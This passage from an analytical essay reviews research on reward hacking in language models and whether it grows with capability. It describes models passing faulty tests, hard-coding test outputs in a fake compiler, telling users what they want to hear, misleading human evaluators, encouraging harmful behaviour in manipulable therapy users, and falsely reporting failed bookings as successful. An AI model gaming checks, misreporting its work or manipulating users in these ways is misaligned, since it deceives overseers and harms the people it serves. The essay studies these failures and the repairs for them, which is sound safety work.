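Raising s from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the incentive to a quarter, so a would have to quadruple to cancel the improvement. Switching to harder tasks also undoes this, as the last row shows. Premise 4 therefore depends mainly on how fast a grows with capability and on whether developers can reduce a by repairing their graders.

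### The same loophole offered to different models

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models in eight settings that each contain an easy exploit. In two coding settings, one unit test expects a wrong output, so a correct program can't pass every test. In a sales setting, there are too few valid sales to meet the model's quota, so it can meet the quota only by logging an invalid one. Being more capable doesn't help a model succeed honestly in these settings, and cheating takes little skill, so they mostly measure how readily a model uses an available loophole.

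Every frontier model the researchers tested gamed the specification in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 least often. They also compared four pairs of open models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model cheated more in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent in relative terms. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others, which fits the large share of code and mathematics in the training data. Part of the increase reflects ability, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat.

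Longer reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort cheated more at high, but for three of them the error bars overlapped. Each model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced cheating. The two Claude models cheated at least as much with no reasoning as at either level.

A second comparison has a clearer denominator. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models 1,000 puzzles about trains. In each puzzle, the model has to write a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A weak grader checks only whether the output labels the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains by name always passes. To catch such lists, the researchers renamed the trains and graded the same output again, because only a real rule still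 works after the renaming.

The counts of unsolved puzzles below are approximate, since they come from rounded accuracy figures.

| Model | Puzzles without a valid rule | Lists that passed the weak grader | Lists as a share of unsolved puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 180 | 4 | 2% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 205 | 83 | 40% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 320 | 32 | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 450 | 0 | 0% |
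| GPT-5 nano | 530 | 368 | 69% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 550 | 0 | 0% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B, trained for longer | 615 | 13 | 2% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini at high effort failed on similar numbers of puzzles, but GPT-5 wrote 4 lists and GPT-5 mini wrote 83, so their ability to solve puzzles honestly explains little of the difference. GPT-5 did not use about 98 percent of its opportunities to write a list. With more reasoning, GPT-5 mini left fewer than half as many puzzles unsolved, yet its number of lists rose from 0 to 83. The model became better at finding the exploit or more ready to use it, and this outweighed its greater ability to solve puzzles honestly. OLMo also began to write lists after longer training, without solving more puzzles, though this rests on only 13 cases.

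Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with verifiable rewards. None of the models without such training used it, but neither did OLMo-3 or GPT-5 mini at low effort. The researchers also had to assume how OpenAI had trained its models.

### Hidden tests on larger programs

Greater capability looks more reassuring in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). *SpecBench* tested coding agents on building 30 programs, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see a specification and a set of tests that each checked one feature. Hidden tests combined those features in ways the specification required. The paper measures reward hacking as the gap between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

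All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but models with lower scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, did much worse on the hidden tests. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates therefore shrank as capability rose, though it didn't reach zero for any model. This supports the claim that stronger models gain less from cheating, but the gap also includes honest work that falls short. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because the agent had written each feature separately and the features couldn't share information. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues don't consider this deliberate, and they found few exploits that were.

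The gap also grew with program size, by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase according to the abstract. The main text gives 27 points and applies the figure to the 90th percentile of runs, so it describes bad cases rather than typical ones. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation, but the largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. If developers give stronger models longer projects, the added length may cancel the improvement.

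One agent working on a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version in the same run was a real compiler and passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search software kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. The researchers trained no model, but choosing versions by visible score favored the exploit just as a training reward would.

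*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks with shortcuts such as skipping a verification step. According to Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, Thaman found that reinforcement learning raised exploit rates from 0.6 to 13.9 percent.

None of these researchers varied how rare the loophole was. They measured how often models use loopholes that are easy to reach or always open, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether stronger models find smaller ones.

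### The spread between strong models

The AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public record of safety tests in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The highest and lowest rates below come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the Claude and Grok figures from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and the Gemini 4 Neon figure from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

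| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and keeps editorial control, though it also runs private evaluations for AI developers. Its definition of cheating is broader than fooling a grader. In one example Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using.

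In the tracker, several of the strongest models cheated least, and the cheating rates of Google's two models differ almost eightfold. A fixed capability threshold, above which models cheat and below which they don't, therefore can't predict how often a model will cheat. How a developer trains the model evidently matters a great deal.

This is weaker evidence against the threshold argument itself, which is about what training rewards once a model can predict its evaluator. Such a model might also recognize a test and behave well during it, particularly if its developer had penalized all the cheating the developer could detect. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as the earlier model Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, but lists the model's awareness of being evaluated as a limitation of its tests. Rates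 also change with the test. Britain's AI Security Institute found that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it examined tried to cheat in cybersecurity evaluations, with GPT-5.4 doing so in 14.1 percent of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

### Noticing and closing loopholes

The error-rate argument can hold even if graders are imperfect at the start, as long as developers can repair them fast enough. An exploit has to be common to matter, and common exploits are easy to find. If half of the accepted answers use an exploit, a reviewer who reads ten of them at random has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing it. If 1 percent use it, reading 300 gives a 95 percent chance of finding it. If 0.1 percent use it, a reviewer who reads 300 will probably miss it, but it also adds little to the reward. Developers could then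 fix the grader and retrain the model before it came to use a rare exploit regularly.

Developers do work this way, at least in part. According to the US standards agency NIST, they describe efforts to detect and prevent reward hacking while training on code, and to reduce it in released models. The fall in special-casing from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the Claude 4 models and the low rates in Gray Swan's tests suggest such efforts can work.

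Helff and colleagues showed that a repair can completely remove the incentive to exploit a loophole. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the weak grader and one with the stricter grader, which renames the trains. By the end, the copy trained with the weak grader received a reward about 3.5 points higher, on a 10-point scale, than its answers earned after renaming. For the copy trained with the stricter grader, the difference stayed near zero. However, the researchers knew exactly what the weak grader failed to check and designed the repair for that.

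Adding more tests is less reliable. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues gave agents visible tests that combined several features. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, but it rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. The added tests helped where the agent could do the work and had lacked only the signal. Developers can also add a judge model that checks whether an answer does what the user asked. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that this takes extra memory and computation throughout training, and a judge has its own loopholes.

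Instructions are an easier remedy. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the exploit in each setting, every model cheated less except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. Some cheating remained, and the researchers expect a smaller effect in real use, where nobody can list every exploit in advance.

An error can also outlast the training round that produced it. MIRI reports that one of OpenAI's reward models gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned creatures such as goblins. The models trained on those scores learned to mention such creatures, and OpenAI used their outputs to fine-tune new models, which then did the same. Correcting the reward model afterwards wouldn't remove those outputs from the training data.

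### Why the training record can't reveal accepted errors

The optimistic case assumes that a reviewer can recognize a wrong answer that the grader accepted. When every success earns the same reward, an exploit looks like any other pass, so a search like METR's for unusually high scores doesn't find it.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a mathematical account of the problem. Let V be the share of attempts that the grader accepts, and H the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the grader never rejects correct work, the model's true accuracy is V(1 − H). Reward rises while accuracy falls whenever V is growing and

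V · (rate of change of H) > (1 − H) · (rate of change of V)

Accuracy falls when the growing share of wrong answers among those accepted outweighs the gain from accepting more answers. If V rises from 50 to 60 percent while H rises from 20 to 40 percent, the reward rises by 10 points, but accuracy drops from 40 to 36 percent.

They also derive what makes H grow, for training that follows the exact gradient of the reward. The log of the odds H/(1 − H) changes at the rate

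V(1 − V) · [(h − g)·(g − n) + H·|h − g|²]

Here g, h and n are the average directions in parameter space that make correct answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers more likely, respectively. The last term is never negative and grows with H, so gaming can reinforce itself. The other term is positive when the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor accepted wrong answers over correct ones. When it is negative and large enough, it reverses the growth.

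In a simple simulated task, reward and accuracy both improved when H started at 10 percent. When H started at 30 percent, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell throughout. The 10 percent result favors the error-rate argument, at least for that task and length of training.

A developer couldn't tell from the reward whether an accepted program is correct. Suppose a grader accepts two programs for the same exercise. Both may be correct, or one may fail on an input that no test covers. The prompts, programs, rewards and parameter updates are identical either way. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor limited to this record can distinguish the two possibilities, even if it stores every probability and gradient. For the same reason, no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking correct answers.

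The proof covers every possibility consistent with the grader's verdicts, but developers usually know enough to rule some of them out. Someone who sees a program exit before the tests run knows it is a cheat without another test. Repair is therefore still possible, but it depends on information from outside the grader. That information is easy to get for an early exit but much harder to get for a subtle fault in a program of 100,000 lines, and more capable models write more programs with faults like that.

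### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues propose getting the missing information from audits, which check whether particular accepted answers are correct. Each update then includes a push against the errors the audits find, without the part of that push that would change the overall acceptance rate. Because the push leaves that rate unchanged, any probability it takes from wrong accepted answers goes to correct ones.

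The experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, which had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so copying the hint always passed. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture in which 30 percent of the examples were correct and 30 percent were wrong answers that the grader accepted. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds.

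| Training | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|
| GRPO without audits (grader accepted 99.4% of answers) | 2.2% |
| Audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |
| Audits of all accepted answers | 97.2% |

The difference is striking, but it took audits of a quarter of the accepted answers. In a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, with half of the 5.3 million answers accepted, that would mean about 660,000 audits. People couldn't check that many, so developers would need a stricter program or another model, and the mistakes of either could become a new loophole. The theoretical guarantee also assumes that the audit labels are correct and cover every accepted error the model produces. The experiment shows that incomplete coverage can be enough when all the errors come from one planted trick, but scattered and unfamiliar exploits would be a harder test.

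### Whether gaming appears gradually or abruptly

Within a single run, the change can look abrupt. In the train puzzles, the reward from the weak grader and the reward after renaming rose together until about step 250, then separated sharply. A developer who checked only at the start would be falsely reassured. Steady reinforcement can produce the same curve, so the sharp separation doesn't imply that the model crossed a capability threshold at that point. If a model uses an exploit in 0.1 percent of answers and the odds double every 25 steps, the share is only 3 percent at step 125, then 11 percent at step 175, 51 percent at step 250 and 94 percent at step 350.

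Results across models show neither a steady rise in gaming with capability nor a common point at which it begins. GPT-5 mini wrote more lists at each higher level of reasoning effort, while the larger GPT-5 wrote very few. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared models only before and after reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether exploit rates grow smoothly or jump during training.

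Nobody has published the direct test of premise 4 proposed earlier, which would train models of increasing capability against the same grader. The evidence on repair is also incomplete, because low cheating rates in finished models don't show how many loopholes developers closed during training, how long each stayed open, or how many the models found again in another form. Developers could publish those figures, but only for the loopholes they have recognized.

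## What carries over from automatic graders to human raters

Simplicia and Doomimir were arguing about human ratings, and Cotra mostly was too. Evidence from test suites and judge models is relevant to their dispute only to the extent that human raters make similar kinds of mistakes.

Training on human feedback resembles training against an automatic grader, because the model usually learns from a reward model, which is an automatic grader and can have exploitable flaws just as a judge model can. Experiments on graders can't show whether the same exploits also fool people. A person who reads the output will reject an exploit that fools only the grader, such as a lone colon given as the answer to an arithmetic problem.

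### How inconsistent raters become a consistent grader

There is a good case that automatic graders are too harsh a test of the error-rate argument. A test suite normally returns the same verdict on the same program every time, and a program can shut down the process testing it, which an answer can't do to a human rater. People also notice oddities, such as a table of stored results where a compiler should be, and they disagree with one another. A wrong answer that convinces only half of them resembles the trigger word in Egashira and colleagues' experiments that worked half the time, which the models stopped exploiting.

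Fitting a reward model removes much of this protection. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes how this happens with sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. In the standard method, the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistake to one that corrects it. Nobody can predict a single rater's verdict, but fitting a reward model to enough of these comparisons averages out the raters' disagreements and keeps their shared bias, so the model scores the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, every time.

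How often raters choose badly doesn't even determine which kind of answer the reward model favors. Imagine ten agreeing answers, each compared with the same correction. For nine of them, only 40 percent of raters prefer the agreeing answer, but 99 percent prefer the tenth, which is unusually charming. The average log-odds is

(9 × (−0.405) + 4.595) / 10 ≈ 0.09

The reward model therefore favors agreement on average, although most raters preferred the correction in nine of the ten comparisons. Shapira and colleagues point out that the reverse can also happen, when a few strong preferences for correction outweigh many mild ones for agreement.

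Differences between raters therefore support the error-rate argument only when they still affect the reward. Once a reward model has averaged them out, the errors that remain are repeatable.

### An exploit that models already use

A model can agree with a user whenever the user reveals a belief, so it can use agreement on a much wider range of tasks than special-casing. To measure how often agreement earns a higher reward, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts.

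They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the model more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement and more truthful on prompts where it favored correction. The loophole is therefore large, but many prompts don't have it.

Its effect also depends on the model's starting habits. Let p be the probability that the untrained model agrees with a particular false belief. At the optimum of training with a KL penalty, this probability changes by

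p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(r/β) for agreeing and correcting answers, and Z is the average for all answers. In words: agreement grows if the reward favors it, and it grows most when the model was undecided. If m₁ is 1.5 times m₀, a model that agreed half the time will agree 60 percent of the time after training. One that agreed 2 percent of the time will reach only about 3 percent.

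This favors the error-rate argument for models that know the facts and rarely defer to users. But at the start of training, models probably agree with users far more often than the unprepared model in Lyu and colleagues' experiments wrote empty answers, which it almost never did. On propensity, the difference between graders and raters therefore mostly favors the threshold argument.

A pass-or-fail grader gives no extra reward for gaming a task the model already solves, but human raters can usually score one correct answer above another. A correct answer with a compliment can therefore outscore the same answer without one. Developers also rely on raters for work that no program can check, where a rater may be unable to tell a good answer from a merely plausible one.

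### What happened to people's judgment after training

The best evidence from human raters predates most of the grader experiments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on two tasks with known answers, then asked people to judge the results.

In the reading task, a version of Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and one to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models' answers. In the programming task, they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, people checked a program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded DeepSeek-Coder-7B for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark.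 This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They judged answers to 250 questions for each task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

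| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Rise in percentage points | 24.1 | 23.5 | 18.3 |
| Relative rise | 59% | 50% | 62% |
| All answers misjudged, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
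| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

The paper's abstract reports increases of 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points, so the relative increases are much larger. The models' actual correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than guessing between two options.

Wen and colleagues also ran the same training with the known answers as the reward. Correctness improved and the false-positive rate rose much less, which suggests that errors in the reward caused most of the problem. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, so lack of effort doesn't explain the problem either.

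The programming result connects graders and raters most directly, because the model was trained only against an automatic grader. Its wrong programs could still pass all three to five tests that a human evaluator wrote for them, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained model's more convincing.

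Amplification and inheritance both raise the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that pass, so an increase alone doesn't distinguish them. But inheritance should also make accepted correct answers more common, and here approval rose with hardly any gain in correctness. That looks more like amplification, although pooling tasks of different difficulty could produce the same pattern.

The evaluators in this study accepted between 30 and 47 percent of wrong answers before training, so the study doesn't test whether rare errors are safe. With errors that common, the error-rate argument would also have predicted a large incentive to game. The study does show that an error rate measured before training can greatly understate the rate afterwards, for people as well as for judge models. The researchers used two small models and, for programming, only ten evaluators, and they didn't vary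 the evaluators' skill or time limits.

It also doesn't show that either model understood its evaluators. Scott Emmons, whom Filan interviewed in episode 33 of the podcast AXRP, discusses a definition of deception that doesn't require such understanding. His example is a child who sweeps dirt under the couch so that the house looks clean. A model can learn to do the equivalent by trial and error if hiding a problem leads people to overrate its work. The threshold argument describes a model that can predict its evaluator, but training can begin to reward misleading behavior before a model can do this.

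### When only 2 percent of users can be manipulated

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to testing a low error rate. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on feedback from another language model that played the users and rated the responses. In each round, they updated the model using the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

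In one setting, users described problems such as gambling, smoking or violent anger to a therapy chatbot. Most wanted help to stop and rated the chatbot on whether it helped. A minority, whom the researchers call gameable, gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behavior. The chatbot also received a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as easily influenced and the others as independent.

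Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and to treat the rest appropriately. In one example, it responded to two versions of a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. The model praised the independent version for recognizing the harm and suggested looking for its causes. It told the gameable version that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

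The error-rate argument holds if gaming is measured as the share of all conversations in which the model misbehaves, because that share stayed small. But a low error rate didn't make the model honest with the users whose feedback was faulty. The model behaved well only where good behavior earned high ratings, which is close to what Cotra calls playing the training game.

The result depends on whether the model can recognize gameable users. In further experiments, half the users were gameable, and the researchers varied the clues that identified them. When the only clue was a favorite color, red for gameable users and blue for the others, the model learned the harmful behavior even faster than it had from descriptions of their character. When the clues were subtle or appeared only during the conversation, the model was less accurate, behaving harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable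 users and 20 percent of those with the others.

Suppose a model with that accuracy met a population in which 2 percent of users were gameable. Only 7 percent of its harmful responses would go to gameable users:

0.02 × 0.75 / (0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.20) ≈ 0.07

The other 93 percent would tend to earn low ratings, so training would probably discourage the behavior. The same 2 percent error rate can therefore be safe or unsafe, depending on what the model knows about the rater.

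That distinction favors the error-rate argument for many paid raters. Williams and colleagues note that a model generally has no information about the annotator who will grade it, so it can only use tactics that work on average across annotators. The exception is annotators who reveal their views while talking to the model. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, because a rater who shares the prompt's mistake will tend to favor agreement.

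Anonymity doesn't stop a model from exploiting errors that nearly everyone makes. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, a booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error message. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It didn't have to identify gullible users, because no user could see the failure.

The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers instructed them to reward harmful responses. The experiments show what training can do with a small amount of faulty feedback, but not how much faulty feedback real users give. The selection method may also have made the exploit easier to learn. Only the top sixteenth of conversations counted as good examples, so 2 percent of users could supply up to a third of them.

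### Finding and repairing raters' errors

Wen and colleagues could count their evaluators' mistakes only because both tasks had known answers. Even when an answer can be checked, raters may not check it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes invented citations as an unusually clear case, because an answer that looks sourced earns the same credit as one that is sourced unless somebody looks up the references, which takes too much work to do routinely. A developer could automate this check, but it is much harder to write a test for a misleading argument or a well-judged compliment.

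People have one advantage over a test suite, which checks only what its author wrote into it. A rater who has heard about invented citations can watch for new ones. But training and selecting raters didn't solve the problem for Wen and colleagues. They gave their raters practice, dropped 10 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers for poor accuracy, carelessness or cheating, and offered bonuses for correct verdicts.

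Automatic repairs also had mixed results. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the model shifted from lying about bookings to talking users out of making them. The model told one user who asked about film festival tickets that reading subtitles could be tiring. Adding ordinary safety data did little to stop the manipulation in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75 percent of the training examples, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the manipulative model's scores on those tests were indistinguishable from the original model's.

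Looking inside the model hasn't provided an easy alternative. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, but it did little better than chance on the models that had learned to mislead evaluators. In earlier research, a similar probe scored 99.3 percent, where chance is 50, at detecting faulty programs from a deliberately corrupted model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* adopts the cautious reading that such a probe has failed to transfer to a new task, which leaves open whether the model represents the problem internally.

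Shapira and colleagues propose a repair aimed at one known bias. Whenever the reward favors agreement with a false belief, the developer subtracts

β · ln(m₁/m₀)

from the score of every agreeing answer. This is just enough to keep agreement at its rate before training. If m₁ is 1.5 times m₀ and β is 0.2, the penalty is about 0.08. Among all the corrections that prevent an increase in sycophancy, it changes the result of training least, but the researchers have proved this only for idealized training and haven't tested it on a language model. The developer also needs a program that recognizes when an answer endorses a false belief, including when it does so only by implication. Shapira and colleagues warn that training against such a detector could teach the model to exploit the detector's own systematic errors.
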